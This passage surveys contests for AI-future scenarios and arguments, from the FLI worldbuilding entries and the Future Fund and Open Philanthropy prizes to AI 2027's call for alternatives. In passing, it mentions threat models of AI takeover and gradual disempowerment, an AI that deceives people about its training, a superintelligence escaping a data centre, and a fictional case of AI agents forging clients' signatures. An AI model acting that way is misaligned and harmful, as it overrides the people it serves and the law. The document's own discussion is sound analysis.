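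The Cambridge team questioned whether their world was desirable as much as whether it was likely. Burden thought a central system could help countries deal with shared threats such as climate change and nuclear war, but he also saw a risk of totalitarianism. When he wrote about the enormous amount of data the system would use, he had assumed, without saying so, that people could opt out. Lara Mani called a unified world a nice goal but said she didn't know how realistic it was. Several of her colleagues study catastrophes for a living and had never tried to write about a hopeful future. She said they held back for much of the process before they relaxed into it.

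### The disagreements between the worlds

Most of the disagreements between these worlds were familiar to specialists by 2022. One is whether the world should have a single dominant AI system or many. Burden argued that two powerful AGIs with slightly different values could fight over how best to help humanity, so he preferred one. "Digital Nations" describes many AGIs that live alongside people and found states. Nick Bostrom compared a world under one dominant power with a world with many powers in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that advanced AI might take the form of many separate services.

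"Core Central" has a central mind with half-independent limbs. If the centre can delete any limb that drifts from its aims, this apparent compromise still has all the dangers of a single system. A better test of decentralisation is whether a regional Core could refuse an order and survive. In 2025 the research group Forethought examined a related danger, that a few people could use advanced AI to seize power.

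Another disagreement is about whether to slow AI down or steer it. Vassar thought releasing an AGI safely would take thousands of years' worth of philosophical progress. He could imagine achieving this within a century with AI's help, but found doing it in 20 years laughable. In the scenarios by Yass and the Cambridge team, people build AGI and guide it towards good ends. This dispute was also old. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy had called for people to give up certain dangerous technologies altogether.

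The idea of slowing AI development has since become far more prominent, partly because of FLI itself. In March 2023, the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) argued for stopping short of AGI, an answer his own contest had ruled out. The AI 2027 team's recommended plan of 2026 also relies on delay. These later proposals don't depend on anything in "Hall of Mirrors", and the slowdown they propose is deliberate, whereas much of the slowness in Vassar's world is luck.

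Vassar and Yass also disagree about whether AI can stay useful but limited for decades. Vassar compared his narrow systems to C-3PO, the *Star Wars* robot, which is superhuman in some ways, well below human in others, and stays that way for a long time. Yass thinks it quite likely that AGI will arrive about four years after self-driving cars, with no long period of roughly human-level robots in between. His world does contain an AI that invents and manufactures new materials but can't improve itself, though he warned that an era of such systems might be brief.

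The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length in 2008 whether AI progress would be sudden or gradual. AI 2027 later revived the question in a more testable form by dating each stage at which AI speeds up AI research. Neither Yass nor Vassar explained his timing in that much detail, so it is hard to tell from their worlds what evidence would change their minds.

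"To Light" and "Peace Through Prophecy" have a more unusual disagreement. In "To Light", governments see proof of danger and then build the institution they need. In "Peace Through Prophecy", they improve their institutions first, because existing ones handle even familiar threats such as pandemics badly. The crux is whether today's governments would cooperate if a test of an AI's stored knowledge showed that it expected human extinction. If "Peace Through Prophecy" is right, the main result might be a long argument about whether the test was reliable.

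The ideas behind this disagreement existed before the contest. Hanson proposed government by prediction market in 2000, and Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no single event would alert everybody that AGI was approaching. In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center published a report on how to make an AI reveal what it knows. The two worlds combine these ideas into one fairly precise question about how governments would react to one kind of evidence. The plot of AI 2027 later depended on a similar choice, made by a company with reason to distrust its own AI. The resemblance doesn't show that AI 2027 got the idea from Yass.

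The worlds also differ on whose interests an aligned AI should serve. Burden conceded that his team's AGI had no concern for AIs and so might not object to destroying part of itself. In "Digital Nations", digital persons are fellow citizens, and "AI for the People" brings animals into the discussion. Carl Shulman and Bostrom had written about sharing the world with digital minds by 2021. AI companies have since taken up part of the question, and in 2024 Anthropic hired a researcher to work on the welfare of AI models.

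"Hall of Mirrors" also raises the question of whether a world is good if its people are healthy and comfortable but machines choose most of what they see and want. It won a third prize in a contest for worlds people would want to live in. In 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how humanity could gradually lose its influence without an AI revolt. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and several colleagues developed this worry in 2025 under the name "gradual disempowerment".

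In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, published the same year, Duvenaud said that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which AGI exists and human interests still count. FLI had asked for such a path three years earlier and received 144 entries. Comments by Vassar, one of the winners, suggest that he wouldn't have offered his own entry as a counterexample to Duvenaud's claim.

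## Prizes for arguments that change a funder's mind, 2022 to 2023

Less than three months after the Future of Life Institute named its winners, the Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered far more money in prizes. It asked for arguments that its own beliefs about AI were wrong, rather than stories, and based the largest prizes on how far an argument changed those beliefs. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, took up the idea in 2023. Both funders asked for disagreement directly, whereas the AI 2027 team later asked for it in the form of rival scenarios.

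### The Future Fund's thresholds

Nick Beckstead of the Future Fund announced the prize on 23 September 2022. He wrote that the fund's interest in AI depended on difficult judgement calls that outsiders hadn't examined closely enough. All the concern about AI might be "a misguided sideshow", or the fund might need to care about AI even more or focus on different parts of the problem. A convincing answer could lead the fund to redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. He also wanted to test whether offering large prizes is a good way to gain knowledge.

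Beckstead stated his probabilities for three propositions and set a price on changing them:

| Proposition | His probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
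| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | Not offered |

He defined AGI as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that changed the world as much as such AI would.

Under the first proposition, an essay that lowered his estimate of the risk from 15% to 6% would win $500,000, and one that lowered it to 2% would win $1.5 million. An essay that lowered it only to 12% would win neither, but could still win one of the smaller prizes, which went down to $15,000. If no essay reached a threshold, the fund promised at least three prizes of $50,000 and three of $15,000, or $195,000 in all.

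Pessimists needed stronger evidence than optimists to win the same $1.5 million. Raising the probability from 15% (odds of about 0.18 to 1) to 75% (3 to 1) required evidence 17 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Lowering it from 15% to below 3% required evidence that favoured the safe world by a factor of only about six.

One reader proposed paying in proportion to how much an essay changed the funder's mind. Under the fund's rules, if two essays each moved Beckstead halfway to a threshold, it would be unclear who had earned the prize. A writer with evidence on both sides would also have a better chance of winning by presenting only one side. Another reader answered that large changes of mind are worth disproportionately more. Suppose a funder thinks early and late AGI are equally likely and splits its money evenly between preparing for each. If its estimate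 for early AGI rises to 51%, it shifts 1% of its budget to a use that is about 1% better. If the estimate rises to 60%, it shifts 10% of its budget to a use that is about 10% better, and gains about a hundred times as much. This is a good reason to pay more for large changes, but it doesn't remove the temptation to hide contrary evidence.

The fund planned to judge the entries itself, although many would criticize its own spending. As a check, a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-term predictions, would independently review some entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of the largest prizes, that entrant could receive $200,000.

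Beckstead also asked readers to predict why the prize might fail to change his mind. One reader, who thought the risk was higher than 15%, answered, "I don't know what your cruxes are". The two had probably read the same arguments, so their disagreement had to come from some other belief, and the reader couldn't tell which. Beckstead referred him to a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which splits the case for AI catastrophe into premises and gives each a probability. Entrants could explain which of Carlsmith's numbers were wrong, or propose different premises with their own numbers. This helped, but entrants still had to guess which premise Beckstead was least sure about.

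### The collapse of FTX

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, more than a month before the contest's deadline, and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, added a note to the announcement saying that the prizes, which went up to $1.5 million, were now very unlikely to be paid.

Many people had already written their entries. LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* lists posts tagged for the prize, including Katja Grace's counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk and a long post by a writer called porby on why powerful AI is coming soon. On 21 November, Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, promised a new contest so that this effort wouldn't be wasted. Anything published since the day of Beckstead's announcement could be entered.

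A commenter there doubted that such contests add much good work, since people might have written something just as valuable anyway. porby replied that he almost certainly wouldn't have written his post without a financial incentive, and that he took the time from a week of business unrelated to AI. He also admitted that another prize had tempted him to withhold information to make his entry look more original, though he still published it.

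### Open Philanthropy's contest

Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, opened the new contest in March. Entrants had until 31 May to answer one of two questions:

- What is the probability that AGI is developed by 1 January 2043?
- If AGI is developed by 2070, what is the probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe because it loses control of an AGI system?

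The prizes totaled $225,000, with two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. Authors could sell shares in their possible winnings to investors through the funding site Manifund.

Open Philanthropy dropped the Future Fund's probability thresholds. Instead, a panel of its employees would choose the essays that most informed their thinking. The panelists' probabilities ranged from about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to about 50% for catastrophe. The Future Fund would have paid $500,000 for an essay that moved Beckstead's AGI estimate to 10% or 45%, positions that people on this panel already held.

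Under the rules in Open Philanthropy (2023), an essay could inform a judge by changing the judge's central estimate or the shape of the judge's probability distribution, for example by making very early AGI seem likelier without moving the average. It could also clarify a concept or identify a crux, which would show what research was worth doing next even if nobody's probability changed. Changing the judges' beliefs counted for 67% of the score and clarifying concepts for 33%, so an essay that only identified a crux was probably at a disadvantage. The Future Fund did not mention cruxes for any of its prizes.

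The judges' names were secret so that entrants would not write for one person's beliefs. This made it even harder to know which points might change the judges' minds, because entrants had to persuade several strangers whose estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed by a factor of ten.

### Three of the winning essays

Open Philanthropy received 135 submissions and announced six winners on 29 September 2023. *AGI and the EMH* (Halperin, Mazlish and Chow, 2023) won one of the two first prizes for an argument about interest rates. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, roughly the idea that market prices already reflect what investors can know. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in future or to be dead, so either expectation should make lenders demand a higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate.

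A textbook formula shows why both kinds of future push in the same direction:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + (growth rate × a factor for how quickly extra income loses its value)

If impatience is 1%, the factor is 1, and people expect 2% growth and no extinction, the rate is 3%. It rises to 11% if they expect safe AI to raise growth to 10%, or if they still expect 2% growth but see an 8% chance of extinction each year.

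Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low in January 2023. Halperin and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come. They identified the crux as whether to trust the markets on this question.

Many critics chose the second option. Zvi Mowshowitz and others thought the markets weren't considering transformative AI at all. Investors who do see it coming also have little reason to correct the price, because by the time their bet pays off they will be dead or so rich that the gain won't matter. In the comments on the results, Matthew Barnett objected that expecting advanced AI might make people save more, perhaps to share in the boom or to pay for longer lives, which would push interest rates down. If he is right, we can't infer much from low rates about when investors expect AGI,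 even if markets are efficient. The essay's two options leave out this possibility. Halperin discussed the essay's argument again in the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines* (2025).

The other first prize went to *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023). The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in an AI's abilities. The argument for it often relies on human history. Evolution built human brains slowly, and people then gained abilities through learning and invention far faster than evolution could have produced them. Training might likewise produce something inside an AI that improves much faster than the training itself.

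Pope replied that the human jump has an explanation specific to evolution. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it has learned disappears when it dies, and evolution only slightly changes which traits are common in the next generation. Once humans could pass on knowledge through culture, they stopped wasting most of what they learned. AI training doesn't throw away its progress like this, so there is no similar waste to eliminate and no reason to expect a similar jump. The argument depends on whether the end of this waste explains the whole human jump.

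After the essay won, Mowshowitz wrote *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. Another critic, Max H, objected that the sharp left turn argument is about AI at or above human level, which the training methods of the time didn't produce. Pope answered that he had also considered sudden gains specific to AI, probably at human level or higher, and had argued that people could manage them. Max H then suggested that the crux was instead whether an AI is advanced enough to reflect on its own training and deceive people. Even a small, gradual improvement at that level could be dangerous, Max H argued, so showing that a huge jump is unlikely wouldn't help much.

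Alex Bates won a third prize for *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay on combining uncertain estimates of AI risk. The title alludes to an argument that the expected number of alien civilisations can be high even if there are probably none, because a small chance of a crowded galaxy pulls up the average. Bates claimed that the risk from AI looks much lower once this kind of uncertainty is treated properly. He broke the risk into stages, collected people's estimates for each, and combined them using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to a few high estimates than an ordinary average does. For example, if three people put a risk at 1%, 10% and 50%, their ordinary average is about 20%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to about 9%.

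Part of the disagreement about the danger of AI was statistical. Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the headline figure should have been the ordinary average, which was 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean, saying that it has the better record on complex events. He instead blamed Bates's assumption that people's estimates at each stage were independent, although somebody who is pessimistic about one stage is usually pessimistic about the next. If a pessimist gives 90% to each of two stages and an optimist gives 10% to each, their overall estimates are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Treating their answers as independent lowers the average to 25%.

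### The award for the forecasting tournament

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, superforecasters and specialists estimated the chances of various global disasters and tried to persuade each other. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists. These figures can't be compared directly with the panel's 5% to 50%, which assumed that AGI would arrive and covered more kinds of catastrophe, but they suggest much less concern.

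In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) called the forecasting tournament's results the best recent challenge to the organisation's view of AI. This was awkward for the contest, which had just asked the public for such challenges, because the tournament wasn't an entry. Its results were mainly evidence of what careful forecasters believe, rather than a new argument for those beliefs. Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for later research by the institute that ran it.

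### Did the entries change anyone's mind?

The winning entries were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were, so Chris Leong asked in a comment on the announcement whether Open Philanthropy was now less worried and by how much. Schukraft replied that its staff had no single view, and that even among the judges he wouldn't describe the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". He added that the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their views, so it wasn't surprising that sceptical entries won.

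The essays may still have had an effect. One judge might have changed their mind a good deal while the others didn't, and a crux can be valuable without changing anyone's probability estimates. Shay Ben Moshe asked whether the essays had any of the kinds of influence listed in the rules, but nobody from Open Philanthropy answered him in the days that followed. The judges said they found some arguments in the winning essays much more compelling than others, but didn't say which. Mowshowitz complained that readers couldn't tell which points had been useful and which the judges had rejected, and he expected most of the effort to be wasted.

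Under the Future Fund's rules, essays with this little effect would probably have won only the smaller prizes, which totaled at least $195,000. Open Philanthropy spent $225,000, so the two contests might have cost about the same despite the large difference in their advertised prizes.

### People who reject the question

Beckstead had said the Future Fund might be focusing on the wrong aspects of AI, but several readers of the fund's announcement noticed that showing this could not win a large prize unless it also changed one of his three probabilities. He had named two dangers, loss of control to AI and the concentration of power among those who control it, but only the first appeared in a proposition. An entrant might also believe that some other risk matters more, or that forecasts decades ahead are too unreliable to guide spending.

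One reader noted that cutting the estimated risk from 15% to 1.5% would make AI safety work look a tenth as valuable, and that showing the problem costs ten times as much to solve would have the same effect. The second argument might be easier to make, but it wouldn't win a threshold prize. Another reader pointed out that a probability can leave out what a funder most needs to know. Somebody might put the chance of catastrophe at 50% because they have no idea, or because they are 50% sure of a specific theory on which nearly any advanced AI is fatal. The second view is a strong reason to halt development, while the first gives little guidance. A scenario would probably show this difference, since its author has to describe how the catastrophe happens.

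Other readers had more fundamental objections. One argued that AI safety research rests on an obsolete philosophy that prizes certainty and control, and had no interest in adjusting probabilities within that philosophy. Another feared that the fund would receive only weak arguments and take this as evidence that it had been right.

Beckstead agreed that arguments for focusing on other aspects of AI couldn't win. He said the prize was an experiment, and the fund had started with something it could "communicate and judge relatively cleanly". If it went well, the fund might try other kinds of contest later. He had also chosen to focus on large changes in probability because they have clearer consequences for grants and are easier to recognise. This is a reasonable defence of a first attempt. The fund didn't run another contest because it went bankrupt.

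People with unconventional views could compete, so the objection is too strong if it implies otherwise. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is absurd could argue for a probability near zero and win $1.5 million, and someone who thinks AI can never be controlled could argue for a probability above 75%. The contest left out people whose disagreement didn't affect the probability, and those who thought no such probability could mean much.

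Open Philanthropy's contest was more open because it rewarded conceptual work and accepted related definitions of AGI, but it kept the question about loss of control. Some people who rejected its approach entered anyway. Matt Beard's *AI Doom and David Hume* argued that we can't learn much about the abilities of future AI by reasoning from limited data. Kiel Brennan-Marquez described alternative futures in which misaligned AI cooperates with people, avoids them or ignores them, which was closer to the scenario contests. Neither won, but this is only weak evidence that the framing was to blame, since about 95% of all entries didn't win.

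The choice of judges raised a similar problem. The philosopher David Thorstad asked Open Philanthropy to include outsiders, because its staff held unusual views about AI and like-minded people tend to reinforce each other's opinions. Schukraft shared the worry, since he expected most submissions to come from people who shared the staff's basic worldview, and he admitted that judges might miss an excellent point made in an unfamiliar style. But he wanted the entries to change his colleagues' thinking, and an outside judge would find it harder to represent the staff's point of view.

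Thorstad replied that the arguments Open Philanthropy finds compelling aren't necessarily good ones. The Future Fund's superforecasters would have offered some protection against this, but Open Philanthropy's contest had no equivalent. However, Schukraft was working on a separate project in which staff would talk directly with people who disagreed about AI risk, to agree on a list of cruxes. Talking directly avoids the main difficulty of both contests, because a critic can ask what the funder's real objection is before writing an essay.

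## The AI 2027 authors' call for alternative scenarios

Entrants to the funders' contests had to guess which points might change the judges' minds. People responding to AI 2027 had less to guess, because Kokotajlo and colleagues had published a dated story of what they expected, along with their research on timelines, computing power and the goals of future AIs. On the scenario's home page, they wrote, "We encourage you to debate and counter this scenario", and said they planned to give out "thousands in prizes" to the best alternatives. A footnote invited anyone writing an alternative or a critique to contact them.

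The AI 2027 team wanted alternative scenarios partly for accountability. If critics also make public predictions, people can check years later who was right. Scott Alexander had a more immediate hope, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the scenario might "at least get people talking specifics about why they disagree".

### The terms

The terms appear under "bets and bounties" in the AI Futures Project's *About Us*. The project, the nonprofit that published AI 2027, made four offers:

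| What a reader could do | What the project offered |
|---|---|
| Find an error | $100 |
| Change the authors' minds on an important forecast, so that they would have written a substantially different scenario | At least $250 |
| Disagree about a forecast | A bet, if the two sides could agree on one |
| Write a high-quality alternative scenario | $2,500 |

The home page offers prizes for "the best" alternative scenarios, which suggests a ranking in which a good entry can lose to a better one. But according to the About page, any scenario that is good enough earns $2,500, so 15 good entries would have cost the project $37,500.

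The About page gives no deadline, word limit, judging criteria or cap on the number of payments, and it doesn't name the judges. It links to a page with more information, which may cover some of these points. Instead of criteria, the About page lists three scenarios that would have qualified, all written before the project offered any money: *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of The Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*.

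### The bets and the payments to critics

Within a few weeks of the launch, Kokotajlo and colleagues confirmed two bets. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach their "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would be less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, the forecast Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kulveit will pay $800 if he is wrong and receive $100 if he is right, so the bet favours him only if AI 2027 has less than a one-in-nine chance of being at least as accurate as the older forecast.

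The AI 2027 authors had many more offers to bet, but most were about whether AI would rapidly improve itself in 2027 or 2028, and few people said anything new about what would follow. The authors didn't want to keep betting on the same question, so they asked for conditional bets about what would happen if AI did rapidly improve itself.

Critics who looked for errors had more effect. AI 2027's timelines model extrapolated the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans. One version assumed that each doubling of this length would take less time than the one before. Peter Johnson, a commenter on Reddit and LessWrong, objected that this assumption outweighed everything else in the model, and that even starting from "a sloth with an abacus" would give AGI within a few years.

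For example, suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Then an infinite number of doublings takes only five years, however short the tasks are at the start. The authors admitted they had built this part of the model in a "quick-and-dirty way", but they still thought such a trend was a real possibility.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a physicist, found a bug in how the code calculated AI's effect on the speed of AI research. Fixing it delayed the model's median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, all the corrections together, including a few small ones by the authors, moved the median under Lifland's assumptions from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about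 55% to about 30%.

The project paid Johnson and titotal $500 each for pointing out mistakes that moved one of its main results by more than two years. The authors still rejected most of titotal's critique and thought a 30% chance was high enough to take seriously.

### What happened to the scenario prize

In *forecasts vs. fiction*, a June 2025 interview given about ten weeks after the launch, Kokotajlo said the contest had received about 15 submissions, "of mostly very low levels of quality", although almost a million people had visited the AI 2027 site in its first few weeks. By comparison, the Future of Life Institute's contest, which required a 23-year timeline, two short stories and a piece of art, drew 144 teams, and Open Philanthropy's essay contest drew 135 submissions.

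Later entries don't seem to have changed the authors' opinion. In an AXRP interview with Filan (2026), published more than a year later, Lifland said the alternative scenarios people had submitted "weren't as exciting as we'd hoped". The public reaction to AI 2027 was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected, which made the shortage of good work building on it more disappointing.

The project does not seem to have announced a winner. The AI Futures Project's *Sitemap* lists 17 blog posts from 2025, and none has a title about contest results. In its reply to titotal, the project says "we ran a contest" but names no winner. It praises him for responding with a scenario, "Slopworld", but his $500 was for the mistakes he had found. The project may have paid a scenario writer privately, but there seems to be no public record of anyone receiving the $2,500.

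It is also unclear whether or when the contest ended. Kokotajlo referred to it in the past tense in June 2025, but the promise of prizes was still on the home page after the authors edited it that November.

### How Kokotajlo judged the entries

Kokotajlo called the difference between a good and a bad scenario "a matter of judgment" and looked mainly for plausibility. In one entry that lost points, life went on as normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacked its way out of a data centre and took over. In another, the Pope gave a speech and the world came together under global governance. Kokotajlo thought either was conceivable, and noted that Vice President JD Vance had talked about wanting the Pope to get more involved in AI.

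He also asked whether a scenario was coherent, easy to read, and complete enough. Some entries skipped large parts of the timeline or left important questions unanswered.

His model was *A History of The Future* by Rudolf Laine (who blogs as L Rudolf L). The scenario starts in the present and moves forward one period at a time. It covers politics and ordinary people's lives, explains what the AIs can do and why they are improving, and discusses alignment.

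Plausibility is harder to judge fairly, as one of Lifland's comments to Filan shows. If each month has a 3% chance of some very strange event, any single month will most likely pass without one, so a writer who always picks the most likely course will never include one. Yet the chance of at least one over three years is about 67%. A judge who takes off points for every strange event would therefore favour stories that are too normal as a whole.

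Lifland thought AI 2027 probably had too few strange events, although adding more would have given critics easy targets. He also recalled that the authors gave perhaps a 10 or 20% chance to the goals their AIs develop. They chose those goals because a detailed story needs specifics and they couldn't find a much more likely option. For the same reason, an entrant's papal speech deserves some tolerance. The better objection to that entry is probably that it relies so heavily on one speech, since governments would still have had reasons to compete afterwards.

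### The people he hoped to hear from

When Sun asked whose scenarios he would most like to read, Kokotajlo named people at AI companies. He called it a "crazy open secret" that many of them expect something more or less like AI 2027. If he is right, their scenarios might not have been alternatives to it, but they could still have been valuable. Insiders who share his conclusion may expect a different route to it, and agreement from people building the systems would itself be evidence.

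Kokotajlo also wanted to hear from optimists, and asked them for at least a tenth of AI 2027's detail. They would need to explain how people align the AIs, who decides the AIs' goals, and how that decision can be democratic and fair. OpenAI head Sam Altman had published an optimistic essay on the day of the interview, with predictions for 2025, 2026 and 2027. Kokotajlo was somewhat disappointed because Altman said much less about how to make AI safe or who would control it.

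He thought his own team's slowdown ending was, ironically, the most detailed positive vision of the future with AI that anyone had written. But that ending relies on luck. Lifland told Filan that the authors had tried for some time to write a better one, in which people could still succeed if alignment took longer than two or three months to solve, but that they couldn't make the international politics realistic enough.

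This suggests a reason why optimists didn't answer, though Kokotajlo didn't offer it himself. Many optimists would reject the premises that make the slowdown ending so difficult, that the AIs are deceptive and a Chinese rival is a few months behind. They would have to either branch off early and write most of the story from scratch, or branch off late and resolve a crisis they never expected.

### Why the response was weak

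Kokotajlo gave two general reasons why few people write scenarios, lack of time and fear of embarrassment. He expected people to criticise his own team in 2027 for whatever it had got wrong. These reasons help explain who stayed away, but not why the people who entered wrote such poor scenarios. Writers can also avoid embarrassment by using a pseudonym, as titotal does.

The amount of work involved better explains the low quality. Kokotajlo estimated that AI 2027 took five people working full-time for more than half a year, which may somewhat overstate the size of the team. Lifland recalled three full-time authors, with Romeo Dean working part-time and Alexander contributing far fewer hours, but said the project began more than a year before publication. By either account, it took years of combined work. Sun told Kokotajlo that she had neither the time nor the expertise to produce anything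 like it, and found it a bit intimidating.

Kokotajlo agreed that it would be unfair to expect this much of entrants and suggested borrowing most of AI 2027, but that may save less work than he implied. Lifland said that moving the key events to 2028 or 2029, or making the later progress twice as fast or slow, would have taken the authors a great deal of rewriting. This was one reason they didn't change the story much after finishing their detailed forecasts. Many critics disagreed about speed, so their scenarios would often have needed this kind of rewrite.

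The prize was small for so much work, though Kokotajlo didn't blame it. He guessed that *What 2026 Looks Like* took him two months at half-time, or about 170 hours. A winning entry that took as long would earn about $15 an hour from the $2,500 prize. A scenario with a tenth of AI 2027's detail might take one person three months, lowering the rate to about $5 an hour.

However, entrants to the Future of Life Institute's contest couldn't expect much money either. Its 18 ranked prizes came to $60,000 before team bonuses, or about $420 for each of the 144 teams. A writer with a one-in-five chance of earning the AI 2027 bounty could expect $500 on average. The institute's $20,000 first prize may have attracted people despite the low average, but prize size probably doesn't explain most of the difference between 144 entries and 15.

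Poor publicity may explain more of it. The Future of Life Institute announced its contest separately, with a deadline and a list of questions to answer. AI 2027 made its offer in one sentence on a home page that was mostly about something else. Alexander didn't mention the prizes in his launch post. A few weeks later, Kokotajlo and colleagues published a roundup of reactions. They welcomed an alternative scenario by a writer called Yitzi and asked readers for more bets, with a link to a form, but didn't mention that a scenario could earn $2,500.

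Some capable writers had also already commented on drafts of AI 2027, including Samuel Hammond, who wrote *AI and Leviathan*. A reviewer who has already raised an objection with the authors has less reason to spend another month turning it into a story.

Entrants may also have distrusted the judges, who were apparently the authors they were challenging. The Future Fund had planned to let independent superforecasters review some of its decisions, and the AI 2027 authors arranged outside judges for their bets. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel, will settle the bet with Basch, and the possible judges for the bet with Kulveit include the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. The About page mentions no outside judges or reviewers for the scenarios, which are much harder to judge objectively than bets.

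There is little sign that the authors were unfair. They paid two critics who had moved their dates back by years, and one of the entries Kokotajlo marked down was more abrupt than AI 2027, so he wasn't simply penalizing people who expected slower progress. But potential entrants could have worried about bias, especially if they thought the authors' whole approach was wrong.

titotal shows how the contest could lose a well-qualified critic for that last reason. He understood the authors' model well enough to find errors in it, and he had the patience to write a long critique, but he refused to propose a model of his own. He thought turning his beliefs into precise yearly forecasts would "only cement overconfidence". "Slopworld" let him describe a different future without claiming to predict it, whereas the AI 2027 authors had hoped for rivals who would stand behind their dates.

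## Scenarios written in answer to the AI 2027 call

Some critics wrote dated stories of a different future. The AI Futures Project doesn't seem to have published a list of entries, so it is hard to tell which of them were competing for the $2,500 prize. Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025) say they wrote *A Medium Scenario* for the AI 2027 call. Yitz (2025) doesn't mention the prize in *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, but Kokotajlo judged the story by the prize's standard in the comments, so he at least treated it as an entry.

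Two other writers built on AI 2027, apparently without entering for its prizes. Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, mentions the prizes only to say that he can't afford to offer any. The LessWrong user StanislavKrym wrote *AI 202X* in mid-2025 to challenge AI 2027, and there is no sign that it was submitted.

Other scenarios are less directly connected to the contest. *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline* took up a challenge that Kokotajlo had made to the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* came out of a research training programme in which its author worked with the AI Futures Project team, so it was closer to a collaboration than a contest entry.

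### "A Medium Scenario", period by period

The title refers to the size of AI's effect. In a "low" future, new AI changes little. In a "high" one, superintelligence brings utopia, dystopia or extinction. A "medium" future lies between them, with AI that transforms society but never becomes superintelligent. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues thought at least a medium future was nearly certain within five to ten years. They wrote their scenario to illustrate a plausible future so that people could prepare for its dangers, but they expected it to be wrong about the details and very probably about larger things too.

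**2025.** GPT-5 comes out in the summer and can match an average person on nearly any written question that would take that person an hour. But progress is about to slow. A 32% tariff on chips, which make up about 41% of the cost of a data centre, raises that cost by 13%. More importantly, the easy gains are running out. Companies had recently improved results a great deal, using little computing power, by teaching their models to reason in writing before they answer, but in the scenario this is a one-off gain.

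In the winter, "ShutAI", the story's version of OpenAI, launches OpenConnection, a social network on which AI makes most of the content. OpenConnection can make videos for individual users, whereas an ordinary network can only choose among existing posts, and it gets better at tailoring them with every hour people spend watching.

**2026.** GPT-6 arrives in the summer and is a smaller step than GPT-5 was. AI agents become about as reliable as people, although they still can't manage very long jobs. By autumn companies have cut hiring for new knowledge work by more than two-thirds, and young people protest. Reported unemployment reaches 6% in the winter.

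In spring 2027, ShutAI releases an agent that can replace most office workers. Roughly 4% of people are still smarter than the best AI, and this share hardly changes afterwards. AI research is one of the few jobs that need such people. The models can barely make progress on it, and they use so much computing power that the cleverest humans are cheaper.

In this scenario, nobody has solved alignment. AI agents at a law firm forge their clients' electronic signatures because the clients are hard to reach. They know this is illegal but expect nobody to care, and almost nobody does. The scenario presents the ceiling on intelligence as a relief, because no AI is clever enough to take over.

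**2028 and 2029.** Unemployment passes 10%, and the government sends out $2,000 cheques. JD Vance wins the presidential election after promising a universal basic income and buying personalised advertisements on OpenConnection. His opponent tries to buy the same advertisements, but they mysteriously don't work. By December 2028 humanoid robots can do nearly any physical task. A year later the economy is growing 20% a year and a quarter of the workforce is unemployed.

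In this scenario, a third of Americans still have a job in name in 2035, but perhaps a fifth of those do anything like real work. Everyone else lives in modest comfort and spends the day on OpenConnection. Women have about 0.1 children on average. Medicine advances three times as fast as it did in the mid-2020s, but humanity never masters physics or reaches the stars.

### The ceiling on intelligence

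Until the end of 2026, someone reading the news in the world of "A Medium Scenario" might think they were living in AI 2027, since both stories have improving agents, worried junior programmers and protests. They diverge because the easy gains begin to run out in summer 2025 in "A Medium Scenario" but not in AI 2027. Their events first plainly contradict each other in early 2027. In AI 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress in January, while in "A Medium Scenario" the best models that spring are hardly worth using for research.

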